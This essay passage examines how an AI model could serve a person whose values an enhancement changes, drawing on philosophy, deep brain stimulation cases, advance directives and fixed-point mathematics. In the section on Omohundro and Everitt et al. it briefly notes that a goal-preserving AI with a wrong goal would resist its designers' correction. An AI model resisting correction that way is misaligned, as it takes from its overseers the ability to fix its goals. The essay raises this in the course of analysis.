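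Sobel answers that idealisation does have facts to get right, namely facts about the options. The organiser of a careful ice cream tasting has everyone clear their palates and changes the order of the flavours so that people respond to how each one really tastes, without knowing in advance which flavour anyone should prefer. Likewise, a woman who wants to marry a man she has badly misjudged wants a marriage that isn't available. Informed desires deserve authority because they are desires for the thing as it actually is.

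This is a convincing reason to correct Mara's false beliefs, but it justifies much less than Yudkowsky's full list. She can have accurate information about a life without becoming cleverer, kinder or more patient. The tasting also works because tasters keep their preferences from one spoonful to the next, as Rosati's comparison with ice cream shows. In an online discussion of Sobel's objections, Yudkowsky noted that if he were addicted to heroin he would think heroin an excellent idea, and he didn't want that to count as a reason to give it to him. An idealised Mara should know that the implant would make her love mathematics, but she can know this without loving mathematics herself.

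### Different ideals, different answers

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is sympathetic to the idea that a person's values are whatever an idealised version of her would value, but he argues that it can't supply a standard with final authority. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with light bouncing between tiny machines. The machines are computing something that the ordinary Carlsmith has no concept for. The closest comparison is happiness, although the machines probably aren't conscious. The enhanced Carlsmith tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. The ordinary Carlsmith would agree if he went through the same enhancement, but he would also agree if the enhancement had simply corrupted him.

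We can't tell which idealisation processes are good by checking whether they preserve a person's values. If a robot's program contains the goal of making paperclips, we can improve its reasoning and check that the goal is unchanged. People have no written goal to check. Their desires, habits and principles conflict, and the idealisation is supposed to determine what they value.

Full information doesn't determine a single process of idealization. Suppose a novel containing no falsehoods or bad arguments turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns this can't tell from the facts alone whether her ideal self should read it. The order in which she reads books or meets people might also affect what she ends up valuing, even if she eventually reads and meets them all. And if Hume was right that facts don't settle what to want, knowing every fact won't settle it.

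A person could choose the process for idealizing her values that she now favours. But she may be torn between several, or prefer the wrong one, as someone would if he wanted to make his beliefs permanent before he had learned much. Or she could choose the process that her ideal self would favour, but she needs a process to find out who that is. Almost any process can produce a self who favours it, including brainwashing, because a person brainwashed into making paperclips may be grateful for the brainwashing. Further checks don't solve this. If ten copies of her spend a thousand years approving each step, she can still ask why there aren't a hundred copies and who is checking them.

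Nobody knows whether the various ideal selves would agree. If they didn't, they could bargain. Nick Bostrom has suggested that people who are unsure which ethical theory is right imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates, who use their limited influence on the issues that matter most to them. Several idealised Maras could bargain in the same way.

But the result depends on what happens if the delegates fail to agree. In Bostrom's original version, each has a chance of becoming dictator. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this gives enormous power to anyone who wants to make others suffer. Suppose that 1% of delegates want this, and that the suffering would be 100 times as bad as the best future would be good. Even if every other delegate would create the best future, the expected value of failing to agree is

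0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

The majority would therefore rather give up nearly everything than let the talks fail. Yudkowsky accepted this objection in a 2023 addition to the Arbital entry. One idealised Mara who hated ordinary life could have the same power over the rest, so someone must choose the bargaining rules carefully and justify them too.

### Deciding with an imagined adviser

Carlsmith concludes that a person must partly decide what to value, because her ideal selves can't make the whole decision for her. A friend of his worried that his own idealised self might turn out to be a villain like Voldemort. Carlsmith answers that the friend would be free to reject that self. On Carlsmith's view, what we would want after some process of idealisation is a fact about us, and we still have to choose how to respond to it.

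This doesn't make every choice equally good. Carlsmith doubts that any plausible ideal version of himself would want to torture cats or spend his life eating bricks, so he can treat those choices as mistakes even if his ideal selves disagree about much else. He agrees with a reply that an idealised self's judgment is a useful guide to what is good, even though it fails as a definition. The guide is most reliable when the ideal self is only a little better informed than the real one. It may stay useful for more distant selves if the improvement happens in small steps, each approved by the previous self. Carlsmith likes to imagine a patient, ghostly version of himself who can travel anywhere and watch anything but is no cleverer than he is. He would take this ghost's warnings seriously, but he would trust a civilisation of such ghosts less and less as they became stranger.

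Mara's AI can treat its model of a better-informed Mara as this kind of adviser. It should tell her what it thinks the better-informed Mara would say, why, and which improvements it has assumed, so that she can reject the assumptions as well as the advice. If two reasonable sets of assumptions give opposite answers, it should report both, because reporting only one would make part of the decision for her.

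The adviser also has to start from an actual person, since Yudkowsky holds that an extrapolation must begin with the current self. That is the teacher before the operation and the mathematician afterwards. An AI that kept consulting an idealised version of the teacher after the operation would be enforcing the old Mara's values while calling them her ideal ones.

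## Treatments that already change what patients want

Some medical treatments already change what patients want, so doctors and lawmakers have had to decide which of a patient's wishes to follow. They look for the wishes she held while competent to decide, and if she was competent both before and after treatment, they usually follow the latest. They rarely try to settle which of her values are better or more truly hers.

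### Competent only with the current off

In deep brain stimulation, a device under the skin of the chest sends current to electrodes in the brain. Doctors use it mostly for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease. Switching the current off removes most of the effects, usually within hours.

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens et al., 2004) describes a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease who became manic three years after surgery to implant a brain stimulator. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser did not help. When doctors adjusted the stimulator's current, his insight returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms left him bedridden. No setting in between solved both problems. He could live in a nursing home, lucid but bedridden, or on a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and manage everyday tasks.

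The doctors judged him competent only when the stimulation was off, so they asked him then. He chose to have the stimulation and live on the ward, and they had him legally committed, as he wished.

This case comes closest to the present-values rule, because a man who was not manic decided whether to become manic again. But the doctors had him decide while he was not manic because he was competent then. *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) describes a hypothetical patient, Margaret, whose seizures stop her from weighing information unless her stimulator is on, so her doctors should ask her while it is on.

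The Dutch patient also chose, while competent, to have stimulation that would take away his competence. An AI that put a person's ability to decide above everything else would have withheld the stimulation and left him in bed. The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer suggested that he might have felt authentic when stimulated and alienated when not. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* calls this speculative, because it rests on her reading of the case and not on anything he said. He may have chosen stimulation just to get out of bed.

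### Competent in both states

Competence can't settle which of a patient's preferences should count if she is competent both with her stimulator on and with it off. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, a person can make a decision if she can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate her choice. Meier and D'Sa imagine a patient, Ruth, who can do all of this in either state. She has bowel cancer and must choose between a simple operation that would make her more comfortable and a harder one that might remove the tumour. When the stimulator is on, her mood is low and she wants the simple operation, but when it is off she feels able to face the harder one.

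Meier and D'Sa suggest five ways to proceed:

- Follow the choice Ruth makes in her usual state, since she will probably live with the result in that state.
- Follow her latest choice, which usually gives her the most time to think.
- Follow her earliest choice. This would need a new law, because an earlier decision can't bind a patient who still has capacity.
- Write down her reasons in one state and show them to her in the other.
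- Change the treatments on offer until she picks the same one in both states.

They don't recommend one over the others because they think that would require taking sides on what makes a choice authentic and what makes someone the same person over time. For now, the law follows the latest competent choice, which for Mara after the operation is the mathematician's.

The last two suggestions would help Mara's AI more than a rule about timing. Before the operation it could record the teacher's reasons in her own words, and afterwards read them to the mathematician. It could also look for plans that both would accept, such as a post at the institute that includes running a mathematics club for schoolchildren. Meier and D'Sa admit that showing Ruth her earlier reasons can't produce a neutral verdict, since she always reads them with the device either on or off, but doctors can at least switch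 it back and ask her again.

A competent patient may refuse to change her treatment settings and still choose her own treatment, so doctors may only inform her, discuss the change with her and make a recommendation.

### Asking to be a little happier

Competent patients can refuse treatment, but they have much less power to demand it. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* describes a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety who had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. When he needed a new battery, Matthis Synofzik tried different voltages and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety out of 10. Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins discussed the case in a 2012 article.

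| Setting | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | about 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 4 volts | 10 | none |
| 5 volts | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

They settled on 3 volts, which left him at roughly normal levels of both. The next day he asked for a higher setting because he felt he needed to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, telling him that permanent rapture might be unhealthy and that people should leave room for their moods to rise and fall. The man gave in and went home, and he soon stopped coming to his check-ups.

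None of the four rules explains this refusal. The man wanted the change beforehand and would very probably have liked it afterwards, so any mix of the two selves' scores would have favoured it. He was also better informed than Mara could be, since he had already felt what 4 volts was like. Synofzik and his colleagues argued that doctors have no duty to exceed established therapeutic levels just because a patient wants it, and that patients don't set their own pacemakers either. They didn't think it inherently wrong to make people happier in this way, but they saw no good evidence that it would benefit patients, and the treatment is expensive.

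Lone Frank, who wrote the Nautilus article, objects that few patients understand heart rhythms but everyone is an expert on their own mood. A case from 1986 shows why doctors hesitate. A woman with chronic pain could control the current to an electrode in her thalamus. She found the stimulation erotic and for two years spent whole days on it, neglecting her family and her hygiene. She developed heart rhythm problems and an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current. The case is a strong argument against unlimited control, but a weak one against a slightly higher setting with regular check-ups. By refusing, Synofzik may also have lost the chance to watch over the patient. If Mara's AI refuses to help her find a clinic, she too may go ahead without its advice.

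### How often stimulation changes people

Striking cases are weak evidence of how often such changes happen. *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* (Merner, Frazier and colleagues, 2024) is the best study of what patients themselves care about. Before surgery for Parkinson's disease, each patient named the three personal characteristics they most feared losing, such as humour, independence or kindness. The patients, and a partner, relative or friend of each, rated how strongly the patient showed these characteristics before surgery and six and twelve months after it.

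Of the 49 patients, 23 rated themselves at least one standard deviation higher on one or more of the three characteristics six months after surgery, and 4 rated themselves at least that much lower. The other raters saw gains in 21 patients and losses in 4. The study had no comparison group, and Parkinson's disease can erode the traits people value, so some of the gain may be a return to how patients used to be. The ratings also couldn't capture losses in traits that patients hadn't thought to name.

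Other studies are less reassuring. In *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, a 2025 retrospective study, 12 of 17 patients said they had become less extraverted since starting stimulation, and 14 of their 17 close relatives said the patients had become more neurotic. In *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, which followed 40 patients for three months, relatives reported that the patients thought ahead less. *Deep Brain Stimulation*, a 2025 review, cites a study in which 22% of patients noticed a change in mood or personality, compared with 44% of their carers. Patients may miss changes that others can see, but carers may also be reacting to the strain of the illness.

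Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, reviewed the research and found little evidence that people's basic traits change. But they also found that most samples were too small to detect modest changes, and that there had been only one randomised trial. It is also hard to isolate the effect of the stimulation, because Parkinson's disease gets worse over time and patients often reduce their medication after surgery.

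Frederic Gilbert and colleagues have accused ethicists of overstating the danger, which could frighten patients away from a useful treatment. In *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues agree that ethicists should match their claims to the evidence, but argue that Gilbert has weakened the worry without eliminating it. That seems fair, and doctors can tell patients both that case reports show stimulation can cause mania and that the larger studies suggest most patients keep what they value.

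For psychiatric patients, some change in what they want may be the aim of treatment. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* suggests that relief from obsessive thoughts lets people act more as they want to. But patients don't always get to decide whether to have the treatment. *Deep brain stimulation and revising the Mental Health Act* (Pugh, Aziz and colleagues, 2019) explains how doctors in England and Wales could lawfully perform the procedure for a psychiatric disorder without the patient's consent, and calls for specific safeguards.

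### Asking in advance to be overruled

People with bipolar disorder have episodes of mania or depression, often separated by long periods of ordinary life. During a manic episode, some refuse treatment that they would accept when well. A self-binding directive is a document in which a person who is well tells doctors to treat her in a future episode even if she objects then. It is also called a Ulysses contract, after Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast.

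*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed an online survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to 20,134 people. The questionnaire explained that some people thought a self-binding directive was a good idea and asked whether respondents agreed. Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder who took part, 77% said yes and 10% said no. The study then examined the reasons given by 565 of them. In this group 82% were in favour, and nine in ten of those said that illness distorted their thinking. One wrote, "It is my well views and opinions that should be acted upon."

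The survey probably overstates support. Only 5.6% of the people on the mailing list completed it, even counting carers, and the question's wording favoured a yes. It also can't show what the same people would say during an episode. But many supporters knew compulsion first-hand, since 36% of them had been detained under mental health law, compared with 25% of opponents. And 26 of the 65 opponents said that their thinking when ill was valid too, which is what the enhanced Mara claims about her own values.

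The Netherlands has had a law on self-binding directives since 2008 and revised it in 2020. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, interviewed seven people who had a directive, thirteen professionals and a policy expert. One patient said that without a directive, doctors would have to wait until the patient became dangerous, which never happened in this patient's episodes. Some interviewees thought a directive could make compulsion unnecessary by reminding people of what they wanted when well. The seven had chosen to use directives, though, and few Dutch patients have one. Doctors seldom provide compulsory care on the basis of a directive, partly because the legal procedure is long and complicated.

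English law gives people less power to bind themselves. A valid advance refusal of treatment for a physical illness binds doctors, but according to Hill Dickinson's *The Mental Health Bill*, similar decisions about mental health treatment have lacked statutory force for patients under the Mental Health Act 1983. The Mental Health Act 2025 gives health bodies a duty to help people write "advance choice documents", according to Irwin Mitchell's *What should we look out for with the new Mental Health Act 2025*. These record a person's decisions, wishes and feelings about future treatment.

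A self-binding directive lets the earlier, well self decide, which resembles keeping Mara to her old instructions. The justification is that the episode impairs the patient's judgement and then ends. The well person returns, lives with the consequences and can revoke the directive if she regrets it. Mara's earlier self, the teacher, will not return, so that part of the justification is missing if the AI ignores the mathematician she has become.

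Even in bipolar disorder, the argument weakens when doctors step in early. Early treatment prevents the most harm, but the patient may still be competent at that stage, which Gergel and colleagues identify as the main concern about directives. Overruling her then would be like holding Parfit's Russian nobleman to his document while he was thinking clearly. The United Nations committee on disability rights rejects all involuntary treatment, along with the idea of impaired decision-making capacity used to justify it. Gergel and colleagues reply that many people with the illness want the option of a directive.

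### Dementia and the contented patient

In dementia the earlier self doesn't come back. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed this problem in his 1993 book *Life's Dominion* through Margo, a real patient whom a medical student had described. She had Alzheimer's disease and remembered little, but she enjoyed her books, her painting and her peanut butter and jelly sandwiches, and seemed remarkably happy. Dworkin imagined that, while competent, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious illness once she had Alzheimer's. He asked what doctors should do if she then caught pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure.

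Dworkin distinguished experiential interests, in having pleasant experiences, from critical interests, in living the kind of life one thinks good. Margo still has experiential interests, and antibiotics would serve them. But she can no longer judge her life as a whole. Dworkin therefore thought that her earlier judgement should stand and that the doctors should withhold the antibiotics.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that many people take life as it comes and have no overall plan for doctors to protect. People who sign directives may know little about what dementia would be like for them, and once they have it they can't revise them if life turns out better than they feared. Lyreskog and McKeown point to more recent work that treats this as a problem of transformative experience. Dresser concluded that doctors should care for patients as they are now, and Margo's life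 is plainly worth living to her. In 1999 the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska added that many people with Alzheimer's disease can still value things, even when they need help to act on those values.

Dresser is persuasive about the limits of foresight, and her case is strongest when the patient is content and following the directive would lead to her death. Dworkin can answer that people have no other way to protect their convictions about how their lives should end. English law on refusing treatment is largely consistent with his view. The High Court confirmed in 2003 that a competent adult's advance refusal stays binding after she loses capacity, according to *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* (2005). But a refusal is invalid if the person has since acted in a way clearly inconsistent with it, and the *Explanatory Notes* give the example of a former Jehovah's Witness. Her case is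 easy because she changed her religion while she could still think about it. Margo's enjoyment of sandwiches is much harder to read as a change of mind about medical treatment.

Countries differ more over requests to die. Belgian law requires a patient to be competent both when she asks for euthanasia and when a doctor carries it out (Demuynck, 2026, *Hoe bepaal je of iemand wilsbekwaam is?*). A Belgian with dementia who wants euthanasia must therefore have it while she can still decide, which may be sooner than she would like. Dutch law lets a doctor act on an earlier written request. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld this in 2020, in the case of a woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease whose doctor had put a sedative in her coffee before ending her life.

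Dworkin and Dresser would probably both tell the AI to attend to the enhanced Mara. Dworkin gives Margo's earlier judgement authority only because Margo can't make a new one, whereas Mara the mathematician can judge her life at least as well as Mara the teacher could. Dresser would give priority to the Mara who exists now.

### Drugs that quiet cravings or shift an outlook

Semaglutide and similar drugs for diabetes and obesity reduce appetite, and many users say they stop thinking constantly about food. The drugs may also reduce other cravings. In 2025 Christian Hendershot and colleagues reported a trial in which 48 adults with alcohol use disorder took semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks. Those on the drug craved alcohol less and drank less in a laboratory test, although they did not have significantly fewer drinking days. Deep brain stimulation has also reduced cravings in early studies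 of people addicted to heroin or cocaine.

Doctors who prescribe an appetite drug follow the patient's present values, and her later values seldom conflict with them. Like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, she already wanted to be rid of the craving, so she can consent in the ordinary way. A patient who loved cooking for her friends and stopped caring about it on the drug would be a different case, because she would have lost something she valued for its own sake as well as a craving. A doctor could warn her of this beforehand. Appetite usually returns after people stop the drug, so she could also compare the two states and decide which she preferred.

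Psychedelic drugs such as psilocybin raise more doubts, because they may change a person's outlook within a few hours. Christopher Timmermann and colleagues reported in 2021 that people who attended psychedelic ceremonies moved away from the view that everything is physical, and that the shift lasted at least six months. These people had chosen to attend, so the setting and their expectations may explain part of the shift.

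In 2021 William Smith and Dominic Sisti argued that psilocybin should have a fuller consent process than other psychiatric drugs because it can change personality and worldview as well as relieve symptoms. A patient who wants to be less depressed has not agreed to a new view of reality just by wanting that. Researchers still rely on the consent participants give before taking the drug, and they often ask participants to agree in advance to stay until it wears off. This agreement is a small self-binding directive, justified by a few hours of impaired judgement. Once participants have recovered, their new outlook counts as their own, and nobody holds them to the old one.

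### How Mara differs from these patients

In most of these cases, doctors have a reason to prefer one state because the patient is ill in the other. Mania and dementia impair judgement, and appetite drugs and stimulation treat a disorder the patient wants to be rid of. Mara is healthy both before and after the implant, so the AI can't discount either set of her preferences as a product of illness. It could still follow the law's fallback, the latest competent choice, but that rule was designed for ordinary changes of mind.

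The changes are also usually smaller than Mara's and easier to undo. The stimulation studies mostly measured traits and moods, and none tested whether patients had lost the central purpose of their lives. Ruth's doctors can turn off the current and ask her again the same day, which Mara's implant may not allow.

Doctors can also judge these patients without sharing their state of mind. The Dutch patient's debts and chaotic behaviour were obvious to people who were not manic, and a doctor can tell whether Ruth understands two operations because the doctor understands them too. Suppose the enhanced Mara wants to give away her savings for a reason that no unenhanced person can follow. A doctor could confirm that she remembers the facts and states her choice clearly, but could not check whether she had weighed the facts well. People with the same implant might follow her reasoning, but if the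 implant distorts judgement, it may have distorted theirs in the same way.

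## Whether repeated enhancement settles on stable values

As a mathematician, Mara could want a stronger implant, which might change her values again, and the person it produced could want another. An AI that had just worked out whether to serve the teacher or the mathematician would then have to choose between the mathematician and her successor. This could go on indefinitely, or Mara could reach values she no longer wanted to change.

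### A model of repeated enhancement

Let v stand for a person's values, and E(v) for the values she has after the enhancement that v would lead her to choose. E(v) includes side effects. The teacher chose an implant so that she could teach better, and E(v) was a love of mathematics. Her values are stable when

E(v) = v

so that she either wants no further enhancement or wants only enhancements that leave her ends as they are. Applying E again and again gives the sequence v, E(v), E(E(v)) and so on, which can behave in four ways.

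- One end point: everyone reaches the same stable values, wherever they start.
- Several end points: everyone settles, but where they settle depends on where they started.
- A cycle: a person returns to values she held before and goes round again. Someone who always came to want the opposite of what she had would alternate for ever.
- Endless drift: her values keep moving and neither settle nor repeat.

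A single number is enough to show how the first two differ, although real values would need many. Let x be the share of Mara's concern that goes to teaching, so that at 1 she cares only about teaching and at 0 only about mathematics. Suppose that each enhancement changes x to

0.5x + 0.2

The only value that this rule leaves alone is 0.4, and each round halves Mara's distance from it. Now suppose instead that each enhancement changes x to

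x + 2x(1 − x)(x − 0.5)

This rule does not change a value of 0, 0.5 or 1. The added term is negative below 0.5, which moves Mara towards 0, and positive above 0.5, which moves her towards 1.

| Round | First rule, from 0.1 | First rule, from 0.9 | Second rule, from 0.49 | Second rule, from 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0.490 | 0.510 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.650 | 0.485 | 0.515 |
| 5 | 0.391 | 0.416 | 0.425 | 0.575 |
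| 10 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.075 | 0.925 |
| 12 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

Under the first rule, a devoted teacher and a nearly indifferent one become the same in this respect. Under the second, two versions of Mara who seemed identical at the start end up with very different values. Someone at exactly 0.5 stays there, but a bad week or a persuasive remark from her AI could push her in either direction.

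### What would guarantee a single end point

In 1922 the mathematician Stefan Banach proved what we now call the contraction mapping theorem. It applies when each round shrinks the difference between any two starting points by at least a fixed proportion:

|E(v) − E(w)| ≤ k · |v − w|, with the same k below 1 for every v and w

If this condition holds and the space of possible values has no gaps, there is exactly one stable set of values, and repeated enhancement leads to it from every starting point. The first rule meets the condition with k = 0.5. The second fails it, because one round moves 0.49 and 0.51 from 0.02 apart to 0.03 apart.

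The fixed proportion matters. On a scale with no upper limit, the rule x → x + 1/x brings any two people who start at different points at or above 1 closer together every round. But someone who starts at 1 goes to 2, then 2.5, then 2.9, and never stops rising, because the differences shrink by a smaller proportion each round.

Nobody has measured E for any enhancement, so we can only ask which features would make an enhancement shrink differences. Giving everyone the same facts probably would, at least where people disagree because one of them is misinformed. Letting people choose enhancements by what they already care about probably would not. A person who loves theorems will tend to choose more mathematical insight, and a person who loves children will tend to choose more patience, so each choice moves them further apart, as happens under the second rule.

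The theorem also assumes that E stays the same, but the enhancements on sale will change. If each year's enhancements halved the differences between people but moved them toward a different set of values, people would become more and more alike without their values ever settling. This can happen even with a fixed set of enhancements. Suppose a concentration implant moves Mara halfway to caring only about mathematics, and an empathy drug moves her halfway to caring only about teaching. Each halves the difference between any two people who use it. If she always wants whichever she had less recently, the share of her concern that goes to mathematics will end up swinging between 1/3 and 2/3 forever.

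### Why an ideal agent would keep its ends

One well-known argument implies that the sequence should never start. Omohundro (2008) argues in *The basic AI drives* that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions, the scores they give to outcomes, from modification. A system judges its options by its current goals, and a future version with other goals would usually do less to achieve them.

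In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) proved a formal version of this argument and found where it fails. In their model, every action an agent takes selects the utility function it will use at the next step, and it can pick any function without penalty. The agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts later steps by a factor γ. Whether it changes its goals depends on how it evaluates the future.

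- A hedonistic agent scores each future moment by whatever utility function it will have at that moment. Its best plan is to adopt a function that gives 1 to everything, which earns the highest possible total, 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9.
- An ignorant agent scores the future by its present function but predicts that it will carry on acting as it does now, whatever it does to itself. It is therefore indifferent to changing its goals and may damage itself by accident.
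- A realistic agent scores the future by its present function and foresees that an altered self will act on altered goals. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts out choosing optimally, any later version of itself that it creates will also choose optimally by the original function.

One example is a chess program that finds a bug allowing it to reset its own utility function to a constant 1. A hedonistic program uses the bug and stops caring about chess. A realistic one leaves it alone, because after the reset it would be content with any result and would win fewer games.

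All three ways of judging apply to Mara. She values a year of teaching without the implant at 10, so she accepts the implant only if a year with it scores higher.

| How Mara judges the implant | A year with the implant | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic: by the values she will have | 20 | Accept |
| Ignorant: by her present values, expecting them to last | 13 | Accept |
| Realistic: by her present values, foreseeing the change | 4 | Refuse |

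The model doesn't match Mara's case perfectly, because its ignorant agent gains nothing by changing its goals, while Mara also gets better reasoning. But she made the same mistake as the ignorant agent in her original request, and the AI's warning moves her from the second row to the third.

Everitt and colleagues admit it is nearly true by definition that realistic agents perform well, since these agents judge the future by the same standard that defines good performance. The theorem covers only situations that the agent reaches, and it assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do to it. Preserving a goal can also be undesirable. A realistic agent given the wrong goal would resist its designers' attempts to correct it, and one that was supposed to keep learning what to value might rewrite itself to stop learning.

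If everyone were a perfectly realistic agent, E(v) would equal v for every v. Every set of values, including cruel ones, would be an end point, and two people who started with different values would remain just as different. The argument for goal preservation therefore supports stability but not convergence.

### Why people do not fit the argument

An agent can only preserve goals it already has, and people often have several that conflict. Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), a talk version of Omohundro's argument, gives the example of a chess program that also has the goal of playing checkers and must weigh one game against the other. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to clarify their goals in such cases. Mara has never decided how much a struggling pupil matters compared with her own free time. When she decides, she may have no earlier answer to stay faithful to, so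 clarifying her goals could be the same as changing them.

People also have desires about their own desires. Everitt and colleagues assume that an agent's utility depends only on what it does and observes in the world, and not on any changes it makes to itself. That assumption fails for Mara, who wishes to be more patient, and for Yudkowsky's Fred, who wishes to become someone who hates nobody, because their present values give them a reason to change those values.

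A conflict between present and future wants can have the same effect. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, consider an agent that divides the value of a reward by one more than the number of days it must wait. On Monday it prefers a reward of 30 on Wednesday, worth 30/3 = 10, to a reward of 16 on Tuesday, worth 16/2 = 8. On Tuesday, however, it would take the 16, because the 30 would then be worth only 30/2 = 15. On Monday, therefore, it has a reason to rewrite itself to keep counting the days from Monday. On Tuesday it will then still value the rewards at 8 and 10, and it will wait. One change is enough because its plans now agree from one day to the next.

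People may also choose to keep conflicting preferences. Miller and Yampolskiy imagine someone who wants above all to marry a very charitable person but dislikes coming second to strangers. She could perhaps remove the dislike, but she might feel that no longer minding neglect would change her too much.

Most of these reasons for change disappear once the change is made, as when Fred no longer hates anyone or Mara has decided how much her free time matters. Data on children and adolescents from seven cultures also suggest that inconsistency between values is one cause of value change. People who keep resolving their conflicts might therefore eventually reach stable values. But each conflict can usually be resolved in more than one way, and Mara would have ended up with different values if she had decided in favour of the pupil.

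### Goals that include their own improvement

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has considered a mind whose goal, G, is to bring about something good, such as growth, joy and choice for all sentient beings, and also to replace G with a better goal that keeps to the spirit of G, and then pursue that goal instead. The requirement to keep to the spirit of G is itself part of that spirit, so each new goal includes it too. The danger is that small errors build up over the series G, G₁, G₂ and so on, until the latest goal has little to do with the first.

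Goertzel responds by imagining a goal that is already its own improvement. Such a goal would have to be infinite, because he defines an improvement as adding something, and only an infinite goal could be unchanged by an addition, just as an endless row of 1s is unchanged by putting another 1 at the front. He proposes measuring the distance between goals by converting each into a family of fractal shapes, and thinks it plausible that a series of improved goals gets closer and closer to the infinite one. He compares the series to the Koch snowflake, which starts as a triangle and gains a smaller triangle in the middle of every edge at each stage. Early stages look very different from one another, but by the hundredth the changes are tiny. He concludes that a mind far along such a series might keep roughly the same goals, but he knows of no such reassurance for a mind that starts with human-like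 ones.

Goertzel acknowledges that this is a sketch, and he does not prove that the series converges. Steps can shrink towards zero and still add up to an unlimited distance, as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do. But if each step is at most k times the one before, with k below 1, the total distance can't exceed the first step divided by 1 − k. Under the rule 0.5x + 0.2, Mara's first step from 0.9 is 0.25, and she moves 0.5 in total. If each step were nine tenths of the one before, she could move ten times as far as her first step, so her AI could learn little from a small first change about how far she would eventually move.

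Whether a series settles can also depend on what we measure. The area of the Koch snowflake approaches a limit, but its perimeter grows by a third at every stage, without limit. Similarly, a person's stated principles might stop changing while the way she applies them keeps drifting.

The "spirit" of a goal is the vaguest part of the sketch, since each version of the mind interprets the version before it. Mara might decide that teaching was always about spreading understanding, then that understanding matters wherever it occurs, and then that it matters most in the minds that understand most. Each step is a reasonable interpretation of the one before, but by the end she has no reason to care about a child who can't read.

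### The case for a shared end point

There are three main reasons to expect people's values to converge as their minds improve. The first is that enhancement removes errors. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on how well humanity's long-term future is likely to go, notes that much apparent moral disagreement is about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences.

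Another reason is a shared psychology. People almost everywhere value health, prosperity and control over their own lives, and they would start from similar brains. The third possibility is that moral truths exist and cleverer people would be more likely to discover them, just as mathematicians in different countries arrive at the same theorems. Forethought quotes Bostrom's suggestion that human brains are so badly suited to philosophy that our best philosophers are like dogs walking on their hind legs. If so, today's disagreements are weak evidence of what better minds would conclude.

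### The case against it

Forethought finds these reasons too weak. People with different ends agree about health and wealth partly because both are useful for almost any end. As technology lets people pursue their ends more precisely, they may stop agreeing. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters might turn her life into unbroken bliss with hardly any preferences, and someone who thinks satisfying preferences matters would see that as a loss.

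The essay also compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who walk ten metres from the same spot will be near each other whichever way they go, but after a hundred miles they could be very far apart. People have done little moral reflection so far, so their present closeness is weak evidence about where they would end up, and self-modification could take them much further. The comparison assumes that nothing pulls the walkers together, and whether anything does is the question at issue. But it does show that agreement among unenhanced people can't settle that question.

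Moral truths might not help either. Forethought argues that if they exist, they may well be strange and unwelcome. People might learn them and not care, and if learning them would force people to care, some would prefer not to learn them. If there are none, each person has to rely on the kind of reflection she favours. Carlsmith's rival idealisations of a single person suggest how far these processes could diverge. Even two people who both came to want as much pleasure as possible would have to agree on which experiences were best, including some that no human has had.

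This is a strong argument against exact agreement, which matters to Forethought because it thinks that small differences in values could lose most of the future's potential value. Mara's AI could work with much less agreement. If nearly every route her enhancements might take left her caring whether children learn to read, that would be useful to know even if all her other values differed from route to route.

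Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, question the starting assumption that people with enough time, information and reasoning ability would end up agreeing. They call this the "Axiom of Rational Convergence" and trace it through much thinking about AI, including Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which geometers can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. They prefer to treat disagreement as permanent and manage it through courts, conventions and compromise.

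They also cite evidence that some disagreements persist however much education, information and time people have. Because that evidence comes from ordinary people, it can't refute a claim about ideal reasoners, but it does put the burden of proof on anyone who expects enhancement to bring agreement. Surveys of 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 offer little support for that expectation, since national values moved further apart, most sharply over tolerance and self-expression.

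Competition makes matters worse, because E(v) is supposed to depend on what a person would choose by their own values. If the institute hires only people with the newest implant, Mara may upgrade to keep her post, regardless of what the implant does to her goals. Forethought lists this kind of outcome among the ways a future could go wrong even if people agreed about what was good, because evolutionary pressures would determine the result instead of anyone's decisions. If people's values did converge in such a world, they might converge on whatever helped them compete.

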